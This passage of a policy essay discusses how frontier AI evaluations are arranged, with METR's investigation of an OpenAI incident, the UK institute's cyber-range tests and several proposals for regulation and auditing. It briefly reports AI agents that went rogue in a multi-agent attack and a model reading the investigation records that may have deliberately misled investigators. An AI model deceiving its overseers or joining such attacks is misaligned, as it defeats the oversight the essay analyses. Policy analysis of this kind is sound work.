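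The terms also gave OpenAI some control over the report. METR could describe the general scope and conditions of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them word for word. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. By contrast, Murdoch and colleagues could not get any of the report on the card terminal.

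### Dependence without payment

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, so it did not have the usual form of the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial removed. But the company still decides whether to invite METR back. In a footnote, METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its main findings, which are unflattering and include an estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

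METR also depended on OpenAI for its tools. It used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models because the records were too long for people to read. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the investigators warned this reliance could weaken their work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, was also one of the two models in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose.

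### Tests that a government institute designs

The UK AI Security Institute had more control over its own tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute ran the test on its own network and disclosed that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a set-up mistake had given the models extra access at the start.

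A developer that wanted a reassuring result would not have chosen this test. But the test measures only what the models can do without safeguards, not what a member of the public could make them do. The institute says its result supports the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had given both models for cyber risk. Although an outsider designed the test, OpenAI defined that category and decides what should follow from it.

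### Amodei's proposed law

Several proposals would take some of these decisions away from developers. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would require frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, disclose the results and answer to the government. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. The government could delay or block a dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory testing, which would go further than President Trump's executive order on AI.

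In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and that it let government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The thresholds are easy to check, but they measure the size of a model and its developer, so a smaller company could build something dangerous and stay below them. The framework lists hiring external evaluators as one of the developer's duties, which suggests that developers would choose their own evaluators, as vendors did under ITSEC. A power to block a model would give the evaluators' findings more force, but only if the evaluators report them.

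The political objection is that a company should not write the rules for its own industry. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Anthropic can answer that the law would bind it too and could stop its own training runs, but a large company might accept such restrictions if they were harder on smaller rivals.

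The same concern applies to OpenAI, which published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal was most detailed on preemption, under which federal law would override state laws, and much vaguer on the methods of measurement, the definitions of thresholds and the institutions that would assess models.

Leaving those parts to policymakers might be good, because a regulator could write stricter tests than OpenAI would. But if Congress overrode the state laws before those parts were settled, developers could spend years under a federal system with no thresholds and nobody to apply them.

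### An industry standards body and tests by rivals

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release.

A shared body would make it much harder for developers to shop around for a reviewer, because they would all face the same tests. It could also update those tests faster than a legislature could. But if the companies paid for it and held most of the seats, they would write the specification together instead of separately, and they might all prefer to leave out the same expensive clause. Hassabis's supporters can point out that a government agency supervises the brokers' authority, the model he chose. A similar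 agency for AI would need enough expertise to notice a missing test.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, suggested that leading American and Chinese developers should test one another's models before release. NASA similarly uses competitors as reviewers. A rival would have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But NASA pays its contractors for each fault they find, whereas developers who test one another's models might go easy on each other in the hope of similar treatment. They would also be reluctant to show a rival how an unreleased model works.

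### Reviewers that someone else assigns

A regulator could instead apply the Gujarat reform to AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would assign reviewers, pay them and have other reviewers repeat some of their work. No developer could then reward a lenient reviewer with more business. If the law also guaranteed reviewers access, they would not have to worry about being invited back.

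One objection is that there are too few qualified reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and measuring smoke is much easier than investigating a frontier model. A new reviewer might need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem for complicated work such as financial auditing and suggested assigning an auditor for longer than a year. Longer assignments would save time but let reviewers grow closer to the companies, so backchecks would matter more.

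Either the developer or someone else could choose the independent evaluators who work inside the companies. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to admit such evaluators. Evaluators who see a model during training can raise a problem before the developer has committed to a release. But if the developer selects them and can end their contracts, they have much the same incentives as the auditors hired by Gujarat's ordinary plants.

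Even if developers didn't choose their reviewers, someone would still have to write the reviewers' instructions. If a reviewer chosen at random and paid by a regulator had been allowed to ask only the seven questions about OpenAI's incident, it could have answered only those. A regulator could let reviewers add their own questions and publish any that a developer refused to answer. Developers would object that these reviews could expose trade secrets and never end. A time limit and a confidential annex would address much of that objection without letting the developer choose the questions.
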